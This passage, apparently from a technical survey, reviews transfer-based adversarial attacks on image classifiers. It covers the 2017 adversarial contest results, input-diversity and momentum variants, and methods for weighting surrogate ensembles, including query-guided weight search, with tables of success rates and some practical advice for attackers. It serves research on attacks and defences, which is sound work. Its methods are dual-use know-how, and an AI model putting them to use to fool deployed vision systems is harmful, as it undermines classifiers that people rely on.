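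An attack's score was the share of all image-defence pairs on which it succeeded:

score = (number of successes over all defences and images) / (D · N)

D is the number of defences and N is the number of images. A defence's score was similarly its accuracy over all images and attacks, including targeted attacks. Because the scores were averages, an attack gained more from beating many similar defences than from beating one very good defence.

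The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University that included Dong, won all three tracks. Its non-targeted attack scored 78.2%, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline, and its targeted attack scored 40.2%, compared with 20.0% for the best baseline.

Sangxia Huang came a close second in the non-targeted contest with 77.7%. His attack fooled its hardest opponent 34.1% of the time, while TsAIL's attack fooled its hardest opponent only 13.6%. That opponent was apparently TsAIL's own defence, since a later paper gives 13.6% as the official result for that pairing.

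The defence scores show a similar gap between average and worst case. TsAIL's defence classified 95.3% of images correctly on average but only 11.8% against its most effective attacker. Rafael Moraes finished 24th with an average of 87.2%, yet his defence had the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%. It randomly altered each image before passing it to the defended Inception-ResNet.

That defended Inception-ResNet had won the first development round against 69 other defences, scoring 95.3%. Tramèr's team then released it, and most of the top defences in the final round built on it. Without additions, the network scored only 77.3% in that round, and one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. The images and attacks had changed between rounds, so the release can't account for the whole drop. But it did let attackers use the target itself as a surrogate, as TsAIL did.

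### The weights in the winning entries

TsAIL's non-targeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on a weighted average of the logits of eight networks, the seven from the held-out test plus the older Inception v3 with one-step adversarial training. The older network had a weight of 0.25/7.25, or about 3%, and the others had 1/7.25 each, or about 14%. The four defended networks had 45% of the total weight. The team didn't explain why it gave the older network less weight, but that network's masked gradients would be a good reason.

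The two published accounts of this entry differ in one detail. Dong and colleagues list a 152-layer ResNet, while the contest report lists a 101-layer one.

The targeted entry used different weights for small and large bounds:

| Surrogate | Bound below 8 | Bound of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 1/3 | 4/11 |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | not used | 1/11 |
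| Inception v3 ens3 | not used | 1/11 |
| Inception v3 ens4 | not used | 1/11 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 ens | 2/3 | 4/11 |

The paper by Dong and colleagues names all five networks in the last column but gives only four weights, which sum to 10/11. The team's description in the contest report gives all five weights, which sum to one, so the paper evidently omits one of the weights of 1/11.

This entry also divided each gradient by its standard deviation, added it to the running sum, and rounded the result to a whole number between −2 and 2. A pixel could therefore stay unchanged or change by one or two step lengths, whereas the sign function changes almost every pixel by the same magnitude.

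TsAIL saw no transfer at all in its targeted attacks, so it chose as surrogates well-known public models that defenders were likely to use. This explains the large weight on the defended Inception-ResNet. Many of the defences contained one of these surrogates behind some extra processing, so the 40.2% is not really a transfer rate.

Huang's attack applied small random changes of perspective to the image before computing each surrogate's gradient, and averaged the losses. With a bound of 16 and seven surrogates, two of them defended, it fooled ens3 62.8% of the time and ens4 58.1%. Huang's only requirement for test images was that an ordinary Inception v3 classified them correctly, so some of these errors would have happened without an attack. He left the random changes out of targeted attacks because they greatly reduced success even on the surrogates.

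### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) turned a contest defence into an attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. Several of them had entered the contest as the team iyswim. Their defence randomly resized each image, padded it with zeros, and averaged the defended Inception-ResNet's predictions over 30 random versions. It scored 92.4%, compared with 77.3% for the same network without the random changes.

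The attack, usually called DI (for "diverse inputs"), applies the same operations while it builds the image. Only the first line of the MI-FGSM loop changes. Instead of running the current image xₜ through the surrogates, the attack runs T(xₜ; p):

- with probability p, T resizes the image from 299 pixels wide to a random width between 299 and 329, then pads it to 330 at a random position
- otherwise, T leaves the image alone

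The rest of the loop is the same, including the averaged logits. The gradient passes back through the resizing and padding to the original pixels.

DI can be seen as a way to get extra surrogates with little extra computation. Resizing the input first gives a slightly different classifier with similar accuracy, so every random draw produces a new variant of each surrogate. A change that relies on the exact position of an edge may fool one variant and fail on the next, while changes that work on most variants add up in the running sum. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that images that still fool a model after small transformations lie in a wider region on the wrong side of the boundary, but they present this as a hypothesis to test later.

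Their main experiment used the same seven networks as Dong and colleagues, again with six equally weighted surrogates. The bound was 15, p was 0.5, and each step moved a pixel by one level. They used 5,000 images that every network classified correctly. The table gives the success rate on the held-out model.

| Held-out model | I-FGSM | DI alone | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
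| Inception v3 | 43.7% | 69.9% | 71.4% | 80.7% |
| Inception v4 | 36.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 80.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 33.3% | 64.1% | 64.6% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.4% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 70.9% |
| Inception v3 ens3 | 12.9% | 36.3% | 22.8% | 44.6% |
| Inception v3 ens4 | 15.1% | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 ens | 8.8% | 30.4% | 15.8% | 39.4% |

DI and momentum help about equally on ordinary targets, but DI helps much more on defended ones, where adding it to momentum raises the success rate by 18 to 24 percentage points. Success on the hardest target rises the most, from 15.8% to 39.4%.

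Adding DI weakens the attack on the surrogates. MI-FGSM fooled the averaged model on 95% to 99% of images without DI and on 89% to 95% with it. Raising p increases transfer but weakens the attack on the surrogates further, because it uses the unaltered image less often.

The MI-FGSM column also shows that comparing success rates across studies can mislead. Dong and colleagues attacked the same three defended models with the same six surrogates and got 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3%, whereas the rates here are 22.8%, 26.1% and 15.8%. A bound of 15 instead of 16 seems too small a difference to explain this. The test images and step sizes also differed, and neither study isolates their effect. Comparing DI's 44.6% on ens3 with the earlier paper's 37.6% would suggest that DI adds 7 points, but the gain over MI-FGSM in the same study is 21.8 points.

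### DI against the contest's best defences

Xie and colleagues then rebuilt the top three defences from the contest and attacked them under contest conditions. They used the same eight surrogates, weights and ten steps as TsAIL, and set p to 0.4.

| Defence | I-FGSM | DI alone | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TsAIL (1st) | 14.0% | 22.7% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| iyswim (2nd) | 35.6% | 58.4% | 45.7% | 69.8% |
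| Anil Thomas (3rd) | 30.9% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 64.4% |
| Mean of the three | 26.8% | 43.0% | 35.7% | 51.4% |

The paper's headline result is an average success rate of 73.0% for the combined attack and 66.4% for MI-FGSM. These averages include three baseline networks that were also surrogates, and that every attack fooled more than 90% of the time. Without those networks, the success rates are much lower, but DI adds 15.7 points instead of 6.6.

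The 69.8% against iyswim is close to what an attacker who knew the defence might achieve, because the attack uses the defence's own transformation to craft its images and the network behind the defence is one of the surrogates. Anil Thomas's defence is a fairer test because it compresses, rotates, shifts and zooms the image instead. Against that defence, DI still adds 17.8 points to MI-FGSM.

The attacks had little effect on TsAIL's defence, which runs each image through a network that tries to subtract the adversarial change before classification. TsAIL trained this network by comparing what the classifier computed from the cleaned and original images, either in a late layer or in its logits. Comparing the pixels directly can leave small errors that still mislead the classifier. Random resizing does little to help an attack overcome this defence, and adding momentum to DI made the attack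 slightly less effective. However, the defence's accuracy was only 11.8% against one contest attack.

### Four more changes to the loop

Averaging the logits turns the surrogates into a single differentiable model, so any improvement to a single-model attack also works on an ensemble without changes. Researchers have proposed many such improvements, and four appear regularly in later papers, often combined with DI.

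| Variant | Part of the loop that changes | New operation |
|---|---|---|
| TI (translation-invariant) | the gradient, before normalisation | blur it across neighbouring pixels |
| NI (Nesterov) | the image given to the surrogates | move it ahead along the running sum first |
| SI (scale-invariant) | the gradient | average it over darker copies of the image |
| VT (variance tuning) | the gradient | correct it using gradients at nearby images |

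TI is designed to make a change that works even if the target model relies on slightly different positions in the image. It blurs a single gradient, which has roughly the same effect as averaging the gradients of many shifted copies of the image but adds almost no computation. This works because a convolutional network responds to a shifted image in roughly the same way, only shifted, so the gradient for a shifted copy is roughly the original gradient moved over. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, −1 and 2, and the blur gives them weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The middle pixel's gradient becomes 0.75, so the attack now brightens it along with its neighbours.

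NI uses Nesterov's version of momentum, which computes the gradient at the point the running sum of gradients would move the image to. Wang and colleagues write this look-ahead point as xₜ + α · μ · gₜ. Its distance from the current image depends on how the attack scales each gradient, which makes no difference to MI-FGSM. If the attack divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, then after nine steps the absolute values of the entries of gₜ add up to at most 9. For a 224 by 224 image, which has 150,528 values, and a step of 1.6, the look-ahead then changes each value by less than a ten-thousandth of a level on average. This is too small to have any real effect, so NI needs a larger scaling, such as dividing by the mean absolute value, which multiplies the average change by 150,528, to as much as 14 levels.

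SI relies on the fact that halving all of a photograph's pixel values usually doesn't change the label a classifier gives it. The attack typically makes five copies of the image, dividing the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and averages their gradients. With an ensemble, it combines two of the averaging schemes, because it averages the logits over models but the losses over copies. Each step takes about five times as much computation as it would with a single copy.

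VT measures how much the gradient at the current image differs from the gradients around it:

V(x) = (mean of ∇J over random images near x) − ∇J(x)

The attack adds V to the current gradient before dividing by the norm. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the two ∇J(x) terms cancel, leaving only the mean gradient of the neighbourhood. This is essentially the smoothing that Wu and colleagues had used to remove variations specific to a surrogate. Implementations usually take V from the previous step, so the terms don't cancel exactly. Each step needs a gradient for every sampled neighbour, so VT is much slower than TI or NI.

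### What the variants add against newer defences

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests NI and VT with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a bound of 16 and ten steps. Using one surrogate isolates what each change contributes without an ensemble. The benchmark's five defences are TsAIL's denoiser from the contest, an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing (which adds random noise to the image), and two methods that try to clean the image first, NRP and the diffusion-based DiffPure.

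| Attack | Adversarially trained | TsAIL's denoiser | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| MI-FGSM with NI | 40.8% | 18.2% | 27.6% | 57.7% | 12.7% |
| MI-FGSM with VT | 41.9% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% |
| PI-FGSM | 42.1% | 35.3% | 35.0% | 60.1% | 38.3% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 73.6% | 43.1% | 75.4% | 41.3% |

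NI makes no real difference on any of these defences, though it helps on some ordinary networks, such as VGG-16, where it raises the success rate from 57.9% to 66.5%. VT helps on all five defences and more than doubles the success rate against TsAIL's denoiser.

PI-FGSM is relevant to the idea behind TI, though it is not one of the four variants. When a pixel's change would exceed the bound, PI-FGSM spreads the excess over the surrounding pixels, which produces patches instead of fine noise.

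PI-FGSM did worse than MI-FGSM on three of the benchmark's four undefended vision transformers but nearly tripled the success rate on DiffPure. Coarse patches seem to survive cleaning better than fine noise, even when they are no better at fooling an undefended network.

GRA, a newer method that also changes how the attack computes its gradient, is the strongest in the table. With one surrogate, it fooled TsAIL's denoiser, the contest's best defence, on 73.6% of images. In 2018, DI and momentum fooled the denoiser on 20.0% of images with eight surrogates, though with smaller perturbation bounds on most of the images.

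The results for the adversarially trained network are quite different. The weakest attack succeeds 39.7% of the time, and momentum and VT add only about two points. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including mistakes the network would make on the original photograph. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, so most of that 40% may be unrelated to the attacks.

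### Stronger adversarial training and smaller bounds

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that research on transfer has relied on bounds that are too large and targets that are too weak. They tested 13 attacks, including MI-FGSM and VT, on ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. They used a bound of 4 instead of 16, and an attack succeeded only if it changed the model's prediction, so existing mistakes didn't count.

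Under these rules, even a fairly old defence stopped most attacks. LGV, which makes many surrogates from one network by varying its weights, fooled an undefended model 87.39% of the time but an adversarially trained model from 2020 only 2.17% of the time. Models that resisted white-box attacks well also tended to resist transferred ones. This was not the case with the one-step training that Tramèr and colleagues had criticised.

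The study also measured how much defended surrogates help, an effect the 2017 test with six surrogates could not isolate. Replacing ordinary surrogates with robust ones raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. The effect was larger for BASES, an ensemble method by Cai and colleagues that adjusts its weights using the target's outputs. Its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

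## Methods that adjust the ensemble during the attack

Most of the attacks described so far give the surrogates equal weights, fixed before the first step. Newer methods change the weights, the order in which the surrogates act, or the surrogates themselves while building the image. Unlike BASES, they don't query the target during this process. Their papers report large gains over plain averaging, but most of the methods also use several times as much computation, and the gains don't always come from the adaptation.

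### When equal weights are not equal influence

Suppose an ensemble contains a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Their loss gradients on two pixels are (6, −4) and (1, 2), in arbitrary units. The average is (3.5, −1), so a sign step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Changing both pixels by one level in these directions raises the convolutional network's loss by 10 units but lowers the transformer's by 1. The gradients partly cancel on the second pixel, and the sign function turns the small remainder into a full step.

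Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives (0.6, −0.4) and (0.33, 0.67), which average to (0.47, 0.13). The attack now brightens both pixels, raising the losses by 2 and 3 units. Giving the convolutional network any weight below one third would have the same effect. The problem also arises with logit averaging, where the surrogates' margin gradients replace their loss gradients.

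*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance from averaging the losses of four transformers with equal weights. The images fooled Visformer-S, the surrogate with the largest loss, almost every time, but fooled two of the others less than 80% of the time. This fits the bias of loss averaging towards surrogates that already misclassify the images.

Gradients from different models also often conflict. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.006 between the gradient signs of its surrogates, so on average two surrogates' gradients had opposite signs at almost half the pixels.

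### SVRE: correcting one surrogate's gradient

The stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE), by Xiong and colleagues, keeps every weight at 1/K. It adapts a training technique that makes the gradient from one random example less noisy. Each outer step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the ensemble's loss at the current image xₜ.
2. Make a copy x̃ of the image and update it 16 times (for four surrogates). Each time, pick a surrogate k at random, compute g̃ = ∇Jₖ(x̃) − ∇Jₖ(xₜ) + g, add this to an inner running sum, and move the copy along the sum's sign.
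3. Discard the copy, add the inner running sum to the outer one, and move xₜ along the sign of the result.

At the first inner update, the copy still equals xₜ, so the first two terms cancel and the update follows the ensemble gradient, whichever surrogate SVRE picks. Suppose SVRE later picks the convolutional network from the example, whose gradient at the copy is now (5, −1). The corrected gradient is (5, −1) − (6, −4) + (3.5, −1), or (2.5, 2). SVRE has added only the change in the network's gradient since xₜ, rather than its large original gradient, to the ensemble gradient.

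Xiong and colleagues describe the corrected gradient as an unbiased estimate of the ensemble gradient. It is exactly unbiased if g comes from averaged losses, but only approximately so with averaged logits, because the gradient of the loss on averaged logits is not the mean of the surrogates' loss gradients.

The baseline was logit averaging with a bound of 16 and ten steps. With three ordinary convolutional networks as surrogates and a fourth as the target, SVRE raised the mean success rate of MI-FGSM from 84.1% to 93.6%. With all four as surrogates, it raised the rate on three adversarially trained networks from 44.0% to 54.2%. The gain was much smaller when the base attack was strong; against ordinary targets, an attack that combined SI, TI and DI improved only from 97.1% to 98.4%.

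With four surrogates, plain averaging computes four gradients per step and SVRE computes 36. Xiong and colleagues therefore ran plain MI-FGSM for more steps, up to 360 gradient computations in total, and found that transfer gradually got worse. This shows that extra steps can't replace SVRE, but an attacker could use the extra computation for more surrogates or for variants such as SI and VT.

### AdaEA: weights from trial images

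AdaEA, which Chen, Yin and colleagues, in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, introduced in 2023, gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients also fool the other surrogates. At each step, it does the following:

1. For each surrogate, compute the gradient of its own loss and make a trial image by taking one step along the gradient's sign.
2. Measure every other surrogate's loss on this trial image and divide it by that surrogate's loss on its own trial image. The mean of these ratios, multiplied by 10, is the score.
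3. Apply a softmax to the scores to get the ensemble weights, which are therefore positive and sum to one.
4. Average the logits with these weights and compute the gradient of the loss.
5. Set the gradient to zero wherever the surrogates conflict, then take a sign step.

Small differences in the ratios can produce very unequal weights. Suppose an ensemble has two surrogates, A and B. A's trial image gives B a loss 60% as high as B's own trial image does, and B's trial image gives A a loss 40% as high as A's own does. The scores for A and B are then 6 and 4, and their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

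To find conflicts, AdaEA treats the three colour values at each position as a vector. It computes the cosine between each pair of surrogates' vectors and blocks changes at that position if the average cosine is −0.3 or lower. With four surrogates, the average can't be lower than −1/3, because the sum of four unit vectors with average cosine c has a squared length of 4 + 12c, which can't be negative. So the filter acts only where the four directions almost completely cancel, for example when two point one way and two point the opposite way. It resembles the *TREND* method that changes a pixel only if all the gradients agree, but it blocks far fewer changes.

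The surrogates were two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and Inception v3) and two small transformers. The targets were four larger networks of each type. The attack used 20 steps of I-FGSM with a perturbation bound of 8. The table gives mean success rates on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

| Dataset | Convolutional targets: plain averaging | Convolutional targets: AdaEA | Transformer targets: plain averaging | Transformer targets: AdaEA |
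|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 40.5% | 23.9% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.4% | 66.5% | 64.1% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet | 54.0% | 55.0% | 38.7% | 43.7% |

AdaEA helps most against transformers, but its large gains on CIFAR-10 shrink to 1 and 5 percentage points on ImageNet. Every attack in the comparison runs for the same number of steps, but the amount of computation differs. Cao and colleagues later found that AdaEA takes 5.7 times as much computation as plain averaging.

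The adaptive weights also matter less than the filter. In a CIFAR-10 test that separated the two, plain averaging succeeded 27.3% of the time. Adding only the weights raised this to 39.8%, and adding only the filter raised it to 42.4%. Using both gave 44.8%, 2.4 points more than the filter alone.

The choice of surrogates mattered too. With plain averaging, three convolutional surrogates fooled transformers 10.8% of the time, while three transformers fooled convolutional networks 36.7% of the time. When a third small transformer, Swin-T, replaced Inception v3, plain averaging fooled convolutional targets 43.8% of the time and transformers 54.5% of the time, compared with 42.9% and 51.0% for AdaEA with the original surrogates. But much of the transformer result came from Swin-S, a close relative of Swin-T. AdaEA did better against the two unrelated transformers.

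Chen, Yin and colleagues also report that SVRE did much worse than plain averaging when combined with momentum, 23.0% against 37.1%. They report an inner loop setting of 4, whereas Xiong and colleagues used four inner updates per surrogate, or 16 in total. SVRE may therefore have had only a quarter of its intended updates.

### CWA: flat regions and aligned gradients

The common weakness attack (CWA), from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, also uses equal weights. It is based on an approximation of the loss near each model's weakest point. Let L be the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss, so that the attacker wants L to be low, and let pₖ be the nearest image at which model k's loss L has a local minimum. Then

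Lₖ(x) ≈ Lₖ(pₖ) + ½ (x − pₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (x − pₖ).

Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives at pₖ and measures how sharply the loss curves there. The second term is small if the image x is close to pₖ or if the loss around pₖ is flat. Assuming that distance and sharpness are uncorrelated across models, Chen, Zhang and colleagues bound the average of this term by the average sharpness times the average squared distance. They call an image a common weakness if both averages are small.

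To find flat regions of the loss, CWA averages the surrogates' logits and first takes a step that makes the attack worse. It then recomputes the gradient, takes an attack step from there, and uses the total displacement as its update. This procedure is less likely to get stuck in a narrow dip in the loss, because the second gradient is computed outside the dip.

To get close to every pₖ, CWA takes small steps on the surrogates one after another, computing each gradient where the previous step ended. Suppose two surrogates have gradients g₁ and g₂ at the starting image. After a step of −βg₁, the second gradient is about g₂ − βH₂g₁, where H₂ is now the matrix of second derivatives at the current image. Averaged over both possible orders, the total displacement is about

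−β(g₁ + g₂) + (β²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂).

The last bracket is the gradient of the dot product g₁ · g₂, so the image also moves towards regions where the surrogates' gradients agree. Averaging the two gradients at the starting image would give only the first term. This difference may also help explain why attacking surrogates one after another beat logit averaging in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. The formula describes that attack only loosely, because the attack uses signs and momentum.

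In the theorem that links gradient agreement to distance, the mean squared distance to the points pₖ is at most a negative constant times the sum of the dot products between gradients. If the gradients mostly agree, this upper bound is negative, but a squared distance can't be. The inequality makes sense where the ensemble's gradients sum to zero, but it doesn't justify aligning gradients everywhere.

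The experiments covered 31 target models, including convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. Combined with momentum, CWA beat logit averaging by a reported 30% against the best defences.

### SMER: learned weights that do little

SVRE and AdaEA are designed to reduce the differences between the surrogates' gradients. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this wastes useful diversity, especially when the surrogates are convolutional networks and the target is a transformer. Its method, SMER, uses each surrogate separately. An inner loop goes through the surrogates in random order, using each one once before repeating any.

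Each time SMER visits a surrogate, it multiplies that model's logits by the model's current weight, computes the gradient, and divides the gradient by its L1 norm. It adds the result to an inner running sum and moves a copy of the image. It then adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to raise the cross-entropy loss of the weighted sum of logits. The paper describes this as reinforcement learning, with the loss as the reward. The printed algorithm has no step that keeps the weights non-negative or makes them sum to one.

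These weights have little influence on the image. A positive weight on a single surrogate only changes its softmax temperature, and dividing the gradient by its norm cancels any change in length. The weight therefore has no effect with two classes, and with more classes it only shifts the gradient's emphasis among the wrong labels.

With two classes, raising the reward also oddly favours the surrogates that the image already fools, because it increases the weights of surrogates with negative margins and lowers those of surrogates with positive margins. SMER's advantage therefore probably comes mainly from its many separate updates.

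That advantage is large in Tang and colleagues' results. The surrogates were four ordinary convolutional networks and the bound was 16.

| Base attack and targets | Logit averaging | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, adversarially trained convolutional networks | 44.0% | 54.2% | 37.0% | 62.1% |
| MI-FGSM, robust transformers | 52.9% | 60.4% | 52.0% | 64.6% |
| TI and DI, robust transformers | 57.9% | 71.6% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

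In the first row, the figures for logit averaging and SVRE match those in the SVRE paper, so Tang and colleagues probably reused them instead of rerunning the attacks. Cao and colleagues found that SMER needs 18.6 times as much computation as plain averaging.

### Choosing new surrogates at every step

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* takes a simpler approach, the Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA). Before each step, SEA randomly selects a few surrogates from a larger pool and averages their logits with equal weights.

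The amount of computation in each step depends on how many surrogates SEA selects, not on how many are in the pool. If it selects four out of 20 at each of ten steps, it uses about 18 different surrogates on average. The attacker still has to load all 20, but they take up only about a fifth of the memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

With a pool of four surrogates, using three at a time and using all four together both gave a mean success rate of 45.2%. Using two at a time gave 44.4% and took 3.1 minutes for 1,000 images instead of 5.4. Rotation therefore saves computation but doesn't make the attack stronger than using the whole pool. In targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks, rotating through four surrogates, three at a time, succeeded 33.1% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a fixed set of three.

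When SEA used two surrogates per step from a pool of 20, it succeeded 83.5% of the time with independent random draws and 85.5% when it avoided repeating surrogates. A method that learned which surrogates to select did no better, at 83.0%. Variety seems to matter more here than finding the best surrogates.

### Altering the surrogates

Cao and colleagues instead change the surrogates, making three randomised versions of each transformer. One drops some attention heads, the parallel units that relate image patches to each other. Another multiplies the attention scores by random factors, and the third mixes some internal features with a shuffled copy. Before the attack, an automatic search chooses the amount of randomness for each version by testing how well images made with it fool the other surrogates.

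The attack also triples the step size and reweights the surrogates' losses. Each weight is proportional to (1/Jₖ)ᵇ, where Jₖ is the surrogate's loss and b is usually 2, and the weights sum to one. Surrogates that still classify the input correctly with high confidence therefore get more weight.

In the earlier example, with margins of 4, 1 and −0.5, equal loss averaging gave the surrogates 2%, 30% and 68% of the push. Under this formula with b = 1, the shares become 40%, 34% and 26%, close to the equal shares of logit averaging. With b = 2, they become 94%, 5% and 1%, so the surrogate that is hardest to fool dominates. Cao and colleagues report that the value of b made little difference as long as it wasn't zero. Logit averaging may therefore already provide some of the benefit of reweighting, but the paper's baseline averages losses instead.

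The attacks used four transformers as surrogates, a perturbation bound of 16, and ten steps. The table shows how much each part contributed, averaged over four base attacks.

| Added to equal loss averaging | Transformer targets | Convolutional targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 48.1% |
| Reweighting | 78.6% | 52.6% |
| Triple step size | 87.1% | 65.5% |
| Reweighting and triple step size | 89.2% | 66.9% |
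| Altered surrogates | 93.4% | 78.8% |
| Altered surrogates and triple step size | 98.0% | 88.1% |
| All three | 98.4% | 88.3% |

Altering the surrogates helps most, and tripling the step size helps a lot without adding computation. Reweighting helps when used alone, but it adds only 0.4 points when combined with altered surrogates and 0.2 points when combined with the larger step size.

The full attack also beat the older ensemble methods against convolutional networks. With momentum, it fooled them 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.0% for SMER, 80.9% for SVRE, 69.8% for AdaEA and 57.9% for equal loss averaging. The other methods used the ordinary step size, so some of the lead may come from its larger steps. These averages cover seven networks. The paper lists an eighth target, MobileViTv2, but its column equals the mean of the other seven in all 20 rows, so it is probably a mislabelled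 average.

The attack itself uses six times as much computation as plain averaging. The search for suitable alterations uses another 16 times as much, but only has to run once.

### The methods at equal cost and with equal surrogates

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* tested most of these methods against the same eight targets (two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models). The paper promotes a rival method, but it compares the older ones with plain logit averaging under the same conditions. All the surrogates came from a pool of 20 convolutional networks. The perturbation bound was 16, and the times are for making 1,000 images with momentum.

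| Attack | Surrogates per step (total available) | Success with momentum | On the two transformers | Success with TI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit averaging | 4 (4) | 72.6% | 54.7%, 52.0% | 79.0% | 5.4 |
| SVRE | 4 (4) | 79.8% | 64.7%, 62.5% | 82.5% | 36.8 |
| AdaEA | 4 (4) | 73.8% | 56.6%, 53.5% | 78.3% | 88.7 |
| SMER | 4 (4) | 80.4% | 65.3%, 61.0% | 81.1% | 92.9 |
| CWA | 4 (4) | 73.2% | 55.8%, 47.9% | 65.1% | 9.1 |
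| SEA | 4 (20) | 88.4% | 77.3%, 78.6% | 90.1% | 5.9 |
| Logit averaging | 20 (20) | 93.2% | 85.5%, 87.4% | 94.5% | about 27 |

With four surrogates and momentum, SVRE and SMER improve on plain averaging by 7 to 8 points overall and by about 10 points on the transformers. SVRE takes seven times as long as plain averaging, and SMER takes 17 times as long. AdaEA, whose weights do adapt, gains about one point with momentum and loses slightly with TI. CWA also gains very little, and it does worse than plain averaging on both adversarially trained networks, where its paper reports strong results. This difference might be because the surrogates were all undefended and CWA ran with its default settings.

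SEA draws on 20 surrogates and the other methods use four, so its lead doesn't show that its selection rule is better. An attacker could use the extra computation to average more networks instead. In the last row, plain averaging over all 20 networks takes less time than SVRE with four, and its success rate is 13 points higher.

Attackers who can't get more surrogates can also add DI to plain averaging. With four surrogates, this gave a success rate of 86.5% in about the same time as plain averaging alone, a higher rate than any of the older adaptive methods achieved with momentum. In separate tests with a pool of four surrogates, plain averaging with SI succeeded 69.4% of the time and took 27.3 minutes, while SVRE with momentum succeeded 56.4% of the time and took 46.4 minutes. SVRE can still improve such variants. Xiong and colleagues found that it raised the success rate of TI and DI on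 adversarially trained networks from 83.1% to 93.0%, but they didn't give plain averaging the same computation in that test.

The choice of surrogates can matter as much as these methods. The same paper compared four surrogates from a single family with four from different families, using plain logit averaging with momentum for both. On the six targets that were neither VGG nor DenseNet models, attacks with the mixed group succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with an average of 64.5% for the single-family groups. This gain of about 7 points is similar to SVRE's but requires no extra gradient computations. The best single family, DenseNet, reached 69.9%, only 2 points below the mixed group.

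These results give little reason to reweight the surrogates when compute and diversity are equal. The evidence for updating on one surrogate at a time is stronger, but an attacker should probably try DI, a larger step size and more varied surrogates first.

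## Searching for the weights with the target's answers

The adaptive methods above set the weights using only the surrogates. An attacker who can submit images to the target and see its scores can test a set of weights more directly, by building an image with them and checking how close it comes to fooling the target. Cai and colleagues do this in BASES (Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search), which keeps the surrogates fixed and searches only over their weights. *Consistency Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black Box Adversarial Attacks in Low Dimensional Spaces* (2021) had already used a target's answers to combine surrogates, but its method learns a linear combination of them that imitates the target.

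### The weights as a triangle

With three surrogates, each allowed set of weights corresponds to a point in an equilateral triangle. At each corner, one surrogate has all the weight. At any point, a surrogate's weight is the point's distance from the side opposite that surrogate's corner, divided by the triangle's height. The three distances always add up to the height, so the weights sum to one. The weights are equal at the centre, and a point on a side gives no weight to the surrogate at the opposite corner.

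Each point in the triangle produces an adversarial image, so the triangle can serve as a map of the target's loss on those images. Cai and colleagues drew three maps with VGG-16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet at the corners. Two maps used the same photograph with different targets, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, and the third used another photograph with ResNet-34. The attack worked in different regions on different maps. Three maps are only an illustration, but they suggest that weights that work for one image may fail on another, even with the same target. BASES therefore starts from equal weights for every image.

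### One update of the weights

BASES has two levels. The inner one takes a set of weights and builds an image in ten sign steps on the weighted average of the surrogates' losses, keeping every pixel within the bound. The outer one changes the weights:

1. Build an image with equal weights and submit it to the target. Stop if it works.
2. Pick one surrogate. Make one set of weights with its weight slightly higher and another with its weight slightly lower, then divide each set by its total so that it sums to one.
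3. Build an image with each set, submit both, and keep the weights whose image gives the target the lower loss.
4. Repeat with the next surrogate until an image fools the target or the queries run out.

The step has to be small enough to keep every weight non-negative. The target's loss is the margin loss described earlier, so in a targeted attack a negative loss means success. The attacker can compute this loss from the target's probabilities, without its logits.

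Suppose the surrogates are A, B and C, and each change is a tenth of the average weight, or 0.033. The target losses in this table are invented.

| Image | Weights of A, B and C | Target loss (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.0 |
| A's weight raised | 0.355, 0.323, 0.323 | 1.4 |
| A's weight lowered | 0.310, 0.345, 0.345 | 2.3 |

BASES keeps the weights in the second row, which moves the point in the triangle from the centre towards A's corner. It then adjusts B's weight in the same way. Lowering B's weight by 0.033 and rescaling gives weights of 0.367, 0.299 and 0.334. If the target's loss on the resulting image is −0.2, the target has given the chosen label, and the attack ends after five queries.

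### Why the search needs few queries

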